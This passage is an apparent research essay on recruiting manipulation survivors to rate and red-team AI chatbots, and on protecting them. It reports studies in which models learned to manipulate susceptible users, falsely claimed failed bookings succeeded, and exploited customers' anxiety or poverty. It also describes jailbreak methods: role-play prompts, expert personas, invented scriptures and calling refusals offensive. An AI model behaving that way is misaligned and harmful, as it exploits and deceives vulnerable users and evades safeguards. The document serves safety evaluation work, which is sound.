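Knowing more about a harm can also make people flag less content. *Are You a Racist or Am I Seeing Things?* (Waseem, 2016) compared labels that feminist and anti-racism activists gave to tweets with labels from crowd-workers. The crowd-workers were more likely to call a tweet hate speech. Classifiers trained on the activists' labels performed better, although this may only mean that the activists labelled more consistently. Waseem chose the activists for their knowledge of racism and sexism, so they are closer to counsellors than to survivors.

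Raters' opinions, like their experience, can affect their labels. In *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations*, Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues (2023) asked 109 crowd workers to label misogynistic tweets. The workers' political leanings, personalities and sexist attitudes affected both their accuracy and how readily they flagged a tweet. If survivors of coercive relationships differ from other raters in their views on men and women, those views could explain some of the difference in their labels.

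### Local knowledge of gang language

Researchers at Columbia University wanted software that could detect aggression and grief in the tweets of young people connected to Chicago gangs, so that outreach workers could step in before anyone got hurt. Ordinary readers often can't tell what these tweets mean, so the researchers hired two young men who had left gangs (Frey, Patton and colleagues, 2018, *Artificial Intelligence and Inclusion*). The men interpreted 185 tweets, and the researchers used their explanations to train social work graduate students, who did much of the labelling.

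The men corrected mistakes in both directions. One tweet seemed to refer to a killing, but they recognised it as lyrics by the Chicago rapper Lil Durk. Another seemed to be about smoking marijuana, but they explained that its author was calling the marijuana by the name of a rival he had allegedly killed, which is a way of insulting the rival's gang.

*Annotating Twitter Data from Vulnerable Populations* (Patton, Blandfort and colleagues, 2019), from the same project, compares local experts' labels with graduate students' numerically, which Frey and colleagues did not do. Two other local experts, a community member in his early twenties and an outreach worker in her late twenties, labeled 1,851 tweets with images, as did two graduate students. The table shows the share of tweets each person gave each label.

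| | Student 1 | Student 2 | Local expert 1 | Local expert 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggression | 2.9% | 4.8% | 13.4% | 20.3% |
| Loss | 15.9% | 15.3% | 18.6% | 11.8% |
| Substance use | 11.7% | 17.2% | 12.6% | 12.3% |

The experts and students differed most over aggression. In about 95% of their disagreements about it, the experts saw aggression and the students did not. Many of these disagreements involved hand gestures. The experts knew that "throwing up" a gang's sign shows support and "throwing down" the same sign shows contempt, but the students were no more likely to see aggression when there was a hand gesture.

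The students also saw things that the experts did not. When they disagreed with the experts about substance use in a picture that contained a joint, the students had nearly always applied the label. *Multimodal Social Media Analysis for Gang Violence Prevention* (2018), from the same project, adds that students took raised middle fingers as a sign of disrespect, while the experts considered them neutral.

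These corrections suggest that the experts had real knowledge and were not just quicker to see danger. But they may also have had a lower threshold for labelling something aggressive. Patton and colleagues point out that someone the experts know could die if they miss a threat, and that the students may have played down aggression to avoid stigmatising young Black people. The researchers trained the students extensively but deliberately let the experts define aggression for themselves, so some of the gap may come from different definitions. The experts worked fast and admitted that they sometimes selected the wrong label by accident.

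Nobody checked the labels against what the people who wrote the tweets meant. The experts' readings of song lyrics and hand signs are easy to believe because anyone can look up the song or ask another local person about the sign. It is much harder to confirm a survivor's sense that a chatbot's sympathy is really pressure.

The project gives the best evidence so far that people with first-hand knowledge can teach it to others. At first, the two former gang members didn't see their knowledge as expertise, and they left out vital details because they couldn't tell what outsiders didn't know. The researchers solved this by having them go through tweets with people who knew nothing about gangs. Students later worked out the meaning of a tweet that neither man had interpreted, because they had learned that a clapping-hands emoji can mean shooting someone. Survivors may need similar help to explain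 what they notice. Their knowledge may also be harder to pass on, because a pattern of gradual isolation can't be defined in a glossary the way much of gang slang can.

### Clinicians who rate chatbots

Clinicians know about psychological harm from training and practice. Their ratings show how much disagreement remains even among raters whom everyone accepts as experts.

In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), psychiatrists and psychologists judged more than 1,800 replies to users in serious distress. They found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies from an updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. The clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable.

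How good that agreement is depends on how often the clinicians called replies undesirable. If they called half of the replies undesirable, they would agree on 50% by chance, and kappa would be between 0.42 and 0.54. If they called only a fifth undesirable, they would agree on 68% by chance, and kappa would be between 0.09 and 0.28.

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) found much less agreement. Three psychiatrists rated 360 replies from four language models on eight five-point scales, after a 90-minute group practice session. Their intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in scores reflects real differences between the replies, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. By convention, anything below 0.40 is poor. The psychiatrists disagreed modestly more about replies that risked supporting suicidal thoughts than about replies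 to people with ADHD. Their scores lay an average of 0.60 points from their shared mean for suicide and 0.46 for ADHD.

Interviews showed that the psychiatrists had different ideas of a good reply. One mainly wanted to avoid direct harm, another wanted the person to stay engaged and seek help, and the third looked for awareness of the user's culture and circumstances. They disagreed most about whether replies made the limits of AI clear. The third psychiatrist gave 92% of replies two out of five on this scale, because few reminded the user that an AI, not a professional, had written them. The first was satisfied if a reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. When the first gave a four, the third nearly always gave a two, so an average of three would represent neither opinion.

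Jafari and colleagues conclude that better measurement would not resolve such disagreements. They seem right that it would not settle which standard to adopt, but too pessimistic about measurement itself. A form could include separate questions about whether the reply states that it comes from an AI and whether it recommends professional help. The psychiatrists would probably agree on both answers and could then argue about which of the two matters more.

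VERA-MH, a test of how chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide, takes roughly this approach. The *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) reports an early round with 15 clinicians, whose individual ratings matched only 36% to 48% of the time, depending on the question. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), Bentley, Belli and colleagues later gave six clinicians a form with 30 specific items, such as whether the chatbot had asked directly about suicidal thoughts. Three clinicians rated each of 90 simulated conversations, and their agreement (alpha) was 0.77.

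The form may not be the only reason the clinicians agreed. All six worked for Spring Health, the company behind the test, and they practised together beforehand and received feedback after each batch of 30 conversations. Still, the contrast with the psychiatrists suggests that researchers who compare survivors with ordinary raters should ask about specific behaviour as well as overall impressions. If they ask only a broad question such as "Is this manipulative?", the groups' answers might differ because they understand the word differently. Different understandings of the word may also be why experts and laypeople agreed no better than chance on the hard cases in Google DeepMind's study of manipulative cues.

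The form should also leave space for a survivor to describe a kind of pressure that nobody has put on the list.

### Being right and having a say

There are two reasons to give survivors a role in testing. They may be more accurate than other raters, or they may have a right to help define the harm because people like them suffer it. Weidinger and colleagues make both arguments for raters from targeted groups, describing their judgements as more reliable and more legitimate. The distinction matters because a trial could refute the claim about accuracy but not the claim about rights.

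Standpoint theory offers a general argument that people who have experienced manipulation may label it more accurately. Feminist philosophers such as Nancy Hartsock and Sandra Harding developed the theory from the 1980s onwards, drawing on Marx. They hold that what people can know depends partly on their social position, and that people with little power are sometimes better placed to understand how others use power over them. For example, a live-in maid has to learn her employer's moods, habits and weaknesses to keep her job, while the employer can get by knowing very little about her. The sociologist Patricia Hill Collins made a similar point about Black women who worked in white households. In the same way, a woman with a coercive partner has strong reasons to study how he controls her.

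Many standpoint theorists add that people have to gain this advantage by reflecting on their experience, usually with others who have been through the same thing. This fits the idea of recruiting only survivors who have recognised what happened to them. But the conversations that produce such insight can also spread a shared story that is partly wrong, as Bromley argued about former cult members. Standpoint theory therefore gives researchers a reason to test survivors and an idea of where to look for an advantage, but they still need to run the test.

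The philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò accepts the basic claims of standpoint theory but criticises how people apply them. In his essay *Being-in-the-Room Privilege* (2020), he objects to deferring to whoever in the room seems to represent an oppressed group, because the people who get into the room are rarely typical of the group and those who most need help are usually elsewhere. He also doubts that suffering reliably teaches people anything.

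Both points apply to survivors. A developer would most easily find people who speak English, have a computer and free time, and belong to a support group. It would miss people who are still with a controlling partner or too ashamed to tell anyone about a scam. If the developer then treated its few recruits as speaking for all survivors, it would mistake their particular experiences for general knowledge. Even the two former gang members sometimes interpreted the same tweet differently. Táíwò's objection suggests that developers should still consult survivors, but should recruit widely, ask for reasons and check those reasons as they would anyone else's.

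Taking part in testing also doesn't guarantee any influence. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people involved in red-teaming in China. They report that organisations marginalise vulnerable red-teamers and often discover risks to vulnerable users only after release. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues cite research showing that developers tend to consult affected people without giving them any power over decisions.

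The argument from rights would still hold if a trial found that survivors were no more accurate than anyone else. Experts can measure what guilt does to people, but how much of it a companion chatbot may use when a user wants to log off is partly a value judgement, and it seems fair that those who bear the consequences should have a say in it. The developers of VERA-MH asked people who had experienced suicidal thoughts for feedback on their scoring guide, so those people could influence what counts as a harmful reply without rating any conversations.

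Survivors have a weaker claim to a say in the definitions than the raters in STAR, who belonged to the groups that the hate speech targeted. Most survivors were manipulated by other people, whereas the people at risk from a chatbot are its future users. Former users whom a chatbot drew into a delusional spiral have a more direct claim. So do lonely people who value a warm chatbot and would lose it if developers treated all warmth as manipulation. Survivors should therefore be one of several groups that help write the definitions. Their right to help would not make them correct about whether a particular message fits a definition.

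### What to do when raters disagree

The usual way to combine labels is a majority vote, and it often works. In *Learning from various labeling strategies for suicide-related messages on social media* (2017), two experts relabelled 1,585 tweets on which crowd-workers had disagreed. Where the experts agreed with each other, the crowd's combined label matched theirs about 84% of the time. In the study by Bentley and colleagues, the three clinicians split two to one on 113 ratings, and the psychologist was outvoted in only seven of them.

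A majority vote fails when most raters miss the same kind of manipulation. Suppose a panel of two survivors and three ordinary raters reads 100 conversations. In 20 of them, the chatbot subtly turns the user against her friends, and the other 80 are harmless. Each survivor flags 80% of the manipulative conversations, and each ordinary rater flags 20%. Every rater flags 10% of the harmless ones, and the raters make their mistakes independently.

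On average, both survivors flag about 13 of the 20 manipulative conversations. In about seven of those 13, none of the ordinary raters sees a problem, so the majority outvotes the two survivors, who are right. A majority vote catches only seven of the 20, and adding four more ordinary raters cuts that to two. Patton and colleagues warn of the same problem with the gang tweets, where adding more students would probably not have revealed what the hand gestures meant.

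The developer could instead give each survivor four votes, or look at the survivors' labels separately and act whenever both flag a conversation. Either rule helps a lot if the survivors are as good as the example assumes. The table shows the results in that case and in one where the survivors are merely suspicious and also flag 60% of harmless conversations.

| | Majority of five | Four votes per survivor | Both survivors flag |
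|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulative conversations caught (of 20) | 7 | 13 | 13 |
| Harmless ones flagged if survivors are accurate (of 80) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Harmless ones flagged if survivors are suspicious (of 80) | 9 | 30 | 29 |

A majority vote overrules a minority of raters whether they are right or wrong. A developer can't know whether the survivors are right until it has tested them on conversations with reliable answers. It should weight each rater's labels by those results and not by how often the rater agrees with the rest of the panel, because judging by agreement would make the survivors in the example look like the worst raters.

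Weidinger and colleagues had two raters explain their labels. If the labels were at least two steps apart on the four-point scale, a third rater, the arbitrator, read both explanations and gave a verdict. The researchers kept all three labels. Many arbitrators weighed the arguments carefully instead of picking a side. This method would suit survivors who can say what they noticed, because a good explanation could persuade an arbitrator even when the survivor would be outvoted.

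Arbitration takes time, so it would help to know in advance which conversations need it. Patton and colleagues trained a simple model to predict where students and local experts would disagree. After only 50 tweets, it did far better than chance when it used the content of the images, but poorly when it used only the words. Current language models might do better with text. If they do, a developer could send survivors mainly the conversations on which they are likely to disagree with other raters.

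Whichever method a developer uses to reach a single release decision, it should keep each rater's original label in the published data and report the results for survivors and ordinary raters separately. Researchers could then see whether survivors agree among themselves. If scam victims flag one set of conversations and former cult members flag another, a single "survivor label" would hide the difference, just as a majority vote does.

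## Provoking harmful behaviour from first-hand knowledge

Raters label finished conversations, but red-teamers have to produce them. This matters because a model may treat people differently. If a chatbot exploits loneliness only when a user seems lonely, a tester who writes like a busy professional will never see it, and raters will have no example to label.

### Models that manipulate only some users

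Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed how a model could learn to encourage harmful behaviour in selected users. They trained a small language model, Llama 3 8B, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Some users gave good ratings when the chatbot encouraged them, and their descriptions hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on it. Even when only 2% of users were like this, the model learned to encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It did so even when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility, so other differences between the users were enough for it to tell them apart.

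The usual safety tests did not detect the problem. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored the same as the original on public benchmarks for flattery and toxic language. Mixing standard safety data into the training improved the scores of harmful models but did little to reduce the harm. Filtering the training data with an LLM judge helped in some settings but made the behaviour worse in one, where the model handled bookings. The model trained with the filter talked users out of booking, while the one trained without it lied that failed bookings had gone through.

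These users were simulated, and the models were far weaker than current ones. But developers do train on such ratings. According to OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy*, an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI as saying that the update weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check, and reports that the company ignored expert testers who had commented on the model's behaviour. The parallel is limited, since nothing suggests that GPT-4o flattered only susceptible users.

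There is now better evidence that models target vulnerable people. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models as customer service assistants. They first recorded which of two options each model recommended on its own, such as a $420 refund over a $150 travel voucher. Then they told the model to get the customer to choose the other option. Half of the customer's messages included a sentence disclosing a vulnerability, for example that money was extremely tight, and the other half included a matching sentence that stated the opposite.

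Two LLM judges labelled 619,600 replies. Fourteen of the 15 models pushed the company's choice, and 12 used the customer's distress or lack of money to do so. The table covers the nine open-source models when they were not instructed to hide the goal. The middle column compares each disclosure with its opposite, after subtracting any difference that existed without a sales goal.

| What the customer disclosed | Change in how often the model exploited it | Most common tactics |
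|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | +6.7 percentage points | Promising emotional relief |
| Lack of money | +10.4 percentage points | Presenting the cost as a saving or investment |
| Little knowledge of the subject | −3.4 percentage points | Flattery, appeals to authority or to what others do |
| Nobody to talk to | No clear difference | Offering to be someone the customer can rely on |

Isolation made no difference, which is a little surprising given how much coercive partners and cults depend on it. But each conversation was one message and one reply, which left no time to exploit isolation gradually.

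The models also differed a lot. Gemini 3.6 Flash targeted anxiety almost three times as strongly as the open-source models did, and lack of money about twice as strongly. GPT-5.4 mini was less likely to exploit a user's lack of money than a user's statement that money was no problem, and GPT-6.1 Sol hardly ever pushed the company's choice. Developers can evidently prevent this behaviour, at least in short exchanges.

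### What an ordinary tester would miss

About 2% of the therapy chatbot's simulated users were susceptible, so a tester who picked 50 users at random would have had a 36% chance of picking no susceptible ones. A tester who wrote every message in the voice of an independent, sceptical person could have sent thousands without finding anything. A tester who did find a bad reply might have dismissed it, because a 2% failure rate looks like an occasional mistake until someone checks which users received the bad replies.

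Mentioning a vulnerability can also make a model more careful. *Safer for Whom?* (2026) tested models on questions related to eating disorders and found that high-risk replies were about twice as common when models were given only the question as when they were also given a short biography of the user. A tester who says she has an eating disorder may therefore miss the dangerous answers a model gives to a user who asks for a strict diet without explaining why. Survivors may remember what they used to say and what they kept to themselves, which would help a developer test models with and without such disclosures.

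Raters also need to know whom the tester was playing. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) reports that replies to highly vulnerable users scored about one point lower on a seven-point safety scale when the evaluation took the user's circumstances into account, even if the user had mentioned several of them. In *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026), some real conversations fell from the top safety score to the bottom once an LLM judge was given what the user had revealed over time. In some of these, ChatGPT had given supportive-sounding replies to people whose profiles recorded acute mental health problems. These studies are about unsuitable advice, but a rater could misjudge manipulation for the same reason, since reassurance that is harmless for most people may put pressure on someone who has just said she can't cope alone.

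None of this requires a survivor, however. Jiang and colleagues exposed the targeting with one scripted sentence per message, and anyone can write a sentence saying that money is tight. The case for survivors depends on their knowing about vulnerabilities that researchers have not thought to script. There is some evidence that such gaps matter. Software that Jiang and colleagues trained to detect exploitation of three of the vulnerabilities had an AUC of 0.73 when tested on the fourth, compared with 0.84 for software trained on the same amount of data covering all four. Even familiar vulnerabilities lowered performance by about 0.06 when they were expressed in unfamiliar words. If survivors can identify vulnerabilities that researchers overlook, or supply the words people actually use to admit to them, they could improve both the tests and the detectors.

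Survivors may also have changed too much to play their former selves. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) suggests that vulnerability to manipulation depends on framing and context and isn't necessarily a fixed trait. If so, a woman who left a coercive partner five years ago may not write like someone who still lives with one. She may challenge a chatbot where she would once have apologised, and the model may then behave well.

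Relationships would be a sensible subject for her to start with. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looked for signs of "disempowerment" in real conversations with Claude and found the highest rates in those about mental health and personal relationships. Users had chosen to rate these conversations, so they may not be typical.

### Turning remembered discrimination into tests

The most detailed study of people using their own experience to attack a model is about prejudice. In South Korea, people often assume that graduates of universities outside the Seoul area are less able, and the common word for these universities, *jibangdae*, is derogatory. Kim and colleagues recruited 20 students and graduates of such universities. After a 20-minute introduction, each had 45 minutes to get a chatbot, usually ChatGPT, to produce prejudiced content about people like themselves. They could use templates for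 common attacks.

Participants made 82 attempts. By their own judgement, 52 succeeded, 16 failed and 14 were ambiguous. Most participants struggled at first and improved quickly after their first success. An average attempt took 6.7 exchanges, and the longest took 26.

Participants usually began with something they had experienced, heard about, or worried would happen. They chose a setting and a speaker, added some fictional details, and left the chatbot to supply the prejudice. One participant, a private tutor, had heard from older students that parents in a certain area wanted only tutors from prestigious universities. The tutor wondered whether parents really talked like that and had the chatbot act out such a conversation. Another participant kept reusing a set-up that had worked, changing the speaker each time, for example from a job interviewer to a blind date.

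The survivors also used their memories to decide when to press further. If a reply made them uneasy in a familiar way, they took it as a sign that they were close to provoking harmful behaviour. This is perhaps the best reason in the study to think that survivors could provoke manipulation that other people would not. A tester without such memories might find the same reply only mildly unpleasant and change the subject.

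The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show that experience made anyone a better attacker. Outsiders with the same templates might have succeeded just as often. In STAR, the Google DeepMind study of hateful output, outsiders did about as well as members of the targeted groups. The most popular method in Korea, having the chatbot play a prejudiced person, worked in 26 of 37 attempts and takes no special knowledge to think of.

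The participants also judged for themselves whether their attacks had succeeded. Those who were more sensitive to bias reported more successful attacks (a correlation of 0.49). They may have been better at provoking prejudice, or quicker to call a reply prejudiced. But many participants tried hard to separate their feelings from their judgement, and rated replies that cited statistics as safe even when they found those replies hurtful. A fairer study would have independent raters judge the transcripts without knowing who had produced them.

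Testing for manipulation also differs from testing for prejudice. The participants mostly got the chatbot to insult people like them in a scene they had set up. To test whether a chatbot manipulates its users, a survivor would have to play someone it might manipulate and wait to see what it does. She can't ask for manipulation directly, because a model that manipulates on request may not do so otherwise.

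### Distress, pride and a sense of purpose

Kim and colleagues measured how participants felt before and after the 45 minutes. An effect size here is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes.

| Measure | Change | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Distress | Rose | 1.08 |
| Negative emotions | Rose | 1.00 |
| Awareness of being stereotyped | Rose | 0.71 |
| Regard for their own group | Fell | 0.47 |
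| Personal self-esteem | No significant change | |
| Positive emotions | No significant change | |

An effect size of 1.08 means distress rose in most participants (about 86%, if the changes followed a bell curve). It doesn't measure how distressed they became.

Five of the 20 reacted in ways that worried the researchers. One had a pounding heart and began to accept the chatbot's remarks instead of contesting them. Others felt that their future might not turn out well, or felt drained and ashamed. Several participants took the chatbot's words as society's opinion because it had learned from so many people's writing. Similarly, if a chatbot repeated a former partner's accusations, it might seem to a survivor to confirm them.

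Failing to provoke a harmful reply could hurt testers too. One participant who never succeeded felt ashamed of having repeatedly tried to make the chatbot agree that *jibangdae* students were inferior. But other participants found it comforting when the chatbot refused to insult them. Kim and colleagues suggest counting good replies as achievements as well, so that testers can succeed without getting hurt.

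Most participants nevertheless valued the experience, and 14 of the 20 wanted more time. They described pride in successful attacks, relief at talking about a subject they usually avoid, and a sense that they were protecting other people. Many came away more critical of AI and willing to take part again. These feelings are a benefit, though people who volunteer for such a study are probably more likely than others to find it meaningful.

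The distress arose despite extensive precautions. The researchers warned applicants about the content and gave them a questionnaire on trauma symptoms. They excluded seven of the 117 applicants for signs of hyperarousal, and told them where to find counselling. Researchers with training in counselling psychology watched for distress during the sessions, and participants could stop at any time for full pay. After the task, participants had a breathing exercise, an interview and a debriefing, and could get free counselling for a week. Nobody reported lasting distress, but the researchers did not follow up with participants over the long term. They also did not compare sessions with and without particular safeguards, so it is unclear which ones helped.

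Without a comparison group, we also can't tell how much of the distress came from reading abuse about oneself, since reading any abuse for 45 minutes might upset anyone. Survivors could find testing more distressing, since coercion is often more traumatic than prejudice about one's university, or less distressing, since a chatbot's attempt to sell a subscription may not remind them of what they went through.

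### Faith leaders as red-teamers

Clergy often advise people about grief, family conflict and abuse, so they know a good deal about how vulnerable people talk. In *Red teaming with faith leaders*, Lutz and Weyl (2026) invited 11 Jewish, Christian and Muslim leaders to spend a day testing GPT-5. They came up with 126 scenarios and 738 prompts.

The researchers had suggested sorting scenarios into benign and malicious. The faith leaders objected that people often have mixed motives, and they considered how a request might affect a whole family or congregation. For instance, they worried that a controlling husband could ask a chatbot for a religious ruling and use it to restrict his wife. A tester who thinks only about the person typing would miss this, because the person harmed never sees the chatbot. Survivors of coercive relationships or cults may well think of similar cases.

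Some of the leaders, without formal training in red-teaming, came up with methods that professionals use. They tested ChatGPT with invented scriptures, which it often accepted, or told it that its refusals were offensive. They also noticed that it kept conversations going with follow-up questions but never sent users to a religious leader or community. With one team, it offered to pray for a priest but refused to pray for a rabbi. That may have been chance, since a model can answer the same request differently each time, and the researchers did not report repeating the comparison.

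Lutz and Weyl then turned what the leaders had written into a set of 671 prompts and ran them on GPT-4o. Microsoft's standard content filter, which checks for hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm, flagged only 13% of the replies. The filter gave a score of zero when users seemed to be describing religious psychosis, and missed a user who wanted to max out their credit cards to prepare for the end of the world.

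Many of the prompts were ordinary questions about theology, so the 13% doesn't mean that the filter missed harm in the other 87%. Four new scoring guides based on the leaders' concerns gave more useful results. For example, only 23% of replies referred the user to any human source of help. The audit cost less than $30. Survivors' concerns could become scoring guides in the same way. But the researchers wrote the guides, and one researcher checked the results on only 30 replies per guide, so it is uncertain how well the guides capture what the leaders meant.

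This study had no comparison group either, so a team of psychologists or ordinary believers might have found the same problems. Kim and colleagues cite a case in which medical professionals found clinical risks that technical teams had overlooked, so the advantage may come from knowing the subject, whether that knowledge comes from work or suffering.

### Simulating vulnerable users

A developer could avoid the distress by having a language model play the user. In *PersonaTeaming*, Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026) tested how well such automated attacks work with personas, short descriptions of fictional people. GPT-4o rewrote harmful requests from an existing benchmark as a given persona might have phrased them. The researchers sent the rewritten requests to six models, and GPT-4o judged whether the replies were unsafe. They compared this method with a leading automated one that uses no personas.

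| Persona | Successful attacks | Variety of prompts (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.3% | 0.59 |
| Expert: historical revisionist | 25.7% | 0.58 |
| Expert: political strategist | about 21% | 0.55 |
| Experts generated to suit each request | 22.3% | 0.63 |
| Ordinary user: stay-at-home mother | 14.3% | 0.57 |
| Ordinary user: yoga instructor | 13.3% | 0.63 |
| Ordinary users generated to suit each request | 16.0% | 0.67 |

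The expert personas helped to extract dangerous content from the models, while the ordinary users did about as well as no persona. This result may have little bearing on manipulation, because an ordinary user such as the yoga instructor has no obvious advantage at extracting dangerous content. Nobody tested whether the models would try to manipulate the yoga instructor.

A persona's motives seemed to make attacks succeed, whereas details such as age, job and family mainly made the prompts more varied. The same may be true of manipulation. If so, specifying what a persona hopes for from the chatbot and what she is afraid of losing would help more than specifying that she is a 58-year-old widow.

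Deng and colleagues also had 11 industry practitioners write personas and edit the resulting prompts. Those who edited more had more attacks succeed (correlation 0.79), while those who wrote more personas had fewer succeed (−0.68). The evidence is weak because there were so few people and each had only half an hour, but it suggests that personas work better as a starting point for a human tester than as a replacement for one. One practitioner said most of the prompts sounded like an outsider describing a group. Deng and colleagues agree that personas can be stereotypical, and recommend that people with relevant experience review or co-write them when the stakes are high.

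*Who's Asking?* (2025) and *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) both warn that simulated users can misrepresent stigmatised or marginalised people. *VERA-MH* (2026), which describes a suicide-risk test of the same name, adds that nobody has a good standard for judging how realistic simulated users are. Clinicians know how patients talk in therapy, but people are usually much more direct with chatbots.

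A persona written without survivors' help is likely to describe how manipulation looks from outside. *Lost in Delusion* instructs one simulated user with messianic beliefs to describe cutting off people who question it. But in the Human Line Project's reports, relatives mentioned isolation far more often than the people affected did. A real user might never bring it up, and a simulated user who does may make the chatbot more careful. A persona written this way may also lack the small reactions that keep manipulation going, such as apologising for having doubts or explaining away a friend's advice. Survivors could add these from memory or, better, from old messages.

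Writing a character might also be easier on survivors than playing themselves. The practitioners were more willing to push towards harmful content when they wrote about someone else, and one said that writing "I" felt too close. But the same distance could make the character less realistic, so a survivor should check how it behaves in a few conversations.

Researchers could test these ideas on a model they have trained, using Williams and colleagues' method, to manipulate one kind of user and treat everyone else well. Survivors, trained testers, personas written by survivors and personas written by researchers would each get the same number of conversations to find the hidden behaviour. The researchers would already know what the behaviour was, so they wouldn't have to rely on the testers' own opinion of whether they had found it. If personas written by survivors found it as often as survivors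 did in person, a developer could run those personas thousands of times without putting anyone through the conversations.

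## Recruiting, paying and protecting survivors

A language model can play a character, but a survivor still has to write it and check how it behaves. A developer that wants survivors' help must find people who have good reason to distrust offers from strangers, and then show them more manipulation. How much protection they need depends on how harmful the work is.

### What similar work does to people

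The closest well-studied job is content moderation, in which people look at reported posts and decide whether to remove them. Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *I've Seen Enough*, surveyed 166 moderators who worked for contractors in countries such as India and the Philippines. Questionnaire scores suggested PTSD in 26% of them and depression in 49%. In a smaller US group, trained interviewers also made diagnoses, and data labellers and support staff served as a comparison.

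| | Moderators (19) | Labellers and support staff (26) |
|---|---|---|
| Probable PTSD (questionnaire) | 5 | 4 |
| Probable depression (questionnaire) | 8 | 8 |
| Current PTSD (interview) | 1 | 0 |
| Current mood disorder (interview) | 3 | 0 |
| Major depression at some point in life (interview) | 11 | 7 |

The questionnaires suggested PTSD in five of the US moderators, but the interviewers diagnosed it in one, so questionnaires probably overstate how many moderators have the disorder. Moderators still had higher rates than the comparison group on every measure. But the groups were small, and nobody assessed the moderators beforehand, so some of the difference may predate the job.

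Moderators who spent more hours a day on distressing content did not have clearly worse symptoms, though few spent more than about four hours. Those who thought their employer cared little about wellbeing were more depressed. However, *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, a study of moderators at one company, found that those who saw such content every day were more distressed than those who saw it less often. Both findings about exposure could be right, in which case days off would protect testers better than slightly shorter sessions.

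*When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) argues that red-teaming carries an extra risk because testers help to create the harmful content. Red-teamers in earlier research reported guilt, nightmares, intrusive thoughts and constant alertness, though nobody knows how common these problems are. Knowing that the other party isn't real gives only partial protection. In a virtual version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, people gave electric shocks to a simulated learner. Even those who communicated with her only by text showed physical signs of stress, though less strongly than those who could see and hear her.

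Survivors would more often play the target than the manipulator, and that role has its own dangers. Pendse and colleagues describe actors who played depressed patients for medical trainees and began to have similar symptoms. A survivor who plays someone like her former self has even less distance from the role.

Employers can add to the harm by deciding who is tough enough for the work. Red-teamers in China told Ren and colleagues that managers had replaced men with women, and that a manager had said the work could harm the men's health. A developer could make a similar mistake by sending all the worst material to survivors because it assumes they are used to it.

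### Whether it is paternalistic to keep survivors out

Ethics committees often fear that questions about abuse will retraumatise people. Dragiewicz, Woodlock and colleagues (2023) cite a survey of 114 US researchers, in which 61% said that a committee had raised concerns about asking people about past trauma, and 13% said that a committee had refused to approve a study for this reason.

Most of the evidence on how survivors respond to trauma research is reassuring. Jaffe, DiLillo and colleagues (2015), in *Does it hurt to ask?*, combined 70 samples totalling 73,959 participants. Trauma research caused some immediate distress, especially in interviews with people who had PTSD or a history of trauma, but the distress was not extreme and people generally did not regret taking part. Griffin, Resick and colleagues, in *Participation in Trauma Research*, report that the vast majority of 430 survivors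 of domestic violence, rape or assault tolerated trauma assessments very well.

*Developing Guidelines for Conducting Stigma Research With Transgender and Nonbinary Individuals* cites another meta-analysis, in which about 25% of adults reported being upset by trauma research, and the middle half of the results ranged from 4% to 50%. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because people can be upset by something and still think it was worth doing.

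How distressing survivors find research seems to depend heavily on the task. *The Burden of Research on Trauma for Respondents* describes a study of 100 women with PTSD who were seeking therapy after interpersonal violence. Questionnaires distressed 8% of them, a clinical interview 19%, and talking about the trauma 53%. Even so, 95% were willing to do something similar again. Women who had been revictimised found the assessment more distressing, but the type of trauma made no difference. A developer can avoid the most distressing task, since a survivor can rate a conversation without telling her own story.

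Some researchers consider it paternalistic to treat survivors as uniquely vulnerable, because this implies that they cannot understand the risks. They add that abuse is so common that any large study of women will include survivors. Any large group of ordinary raters will include them too, so some survivors already read manipulative messages at work, often without support. Excluding only the survivors who disclose their past would penalise honesty and leave those who don't disclose it unprotected.

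However, trauma research differs from testing a manipulative model. A researcher on the large meta-analysis, quoted by the University of Nebraska–Lincoln, noted that participants can leave at any time and face no actual threat. A tester can leave too, but the model may really try to manipulate her. Nobody has followed survivors through months of such work. The research therefore gives good reason not to turn survivors away automatically, but much weaker reason to hire them as full-time red-teamers.

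### Finding survivors and checking their experience

Dragiewicz and colleagues interviewed 20 Australian women recruited through specialist domestic violence organisations. The organisations identified suitable women, asked whether they were interested and went through the consent form with them, and the researchers paid the organisations for their help. A developer could work the same way with fraud support services and groups of former cult members. The organisation should make the first contact, so the developer never learns who declined.

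Recruiting scam victims takes particular care, because an unexpected email from a stranger who knows about their loss and mentions a payment looks much like a recovery scam. In a recovery scam, a fraudster offers to get back money that someone lost in an earlier fraud. Applicants should be able to check the offer by calling an organisation they already know, and the developer should never ask them for a fee, a password or remote access to a computer.

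All 20 women in the Australian study described the interview as a positive experience, though the organisations chose whom to invite. The women also stressed that timing matters, and their accounts differed substantially between services that meet survivors at different stages of recovery. A developer should therefore recruit through several services. It should not approach anyone who still lives with a controlling partner, because he may read her messages. Filling some places from a general panel would also help, since members of a support group may share one explanation of what happened to them.

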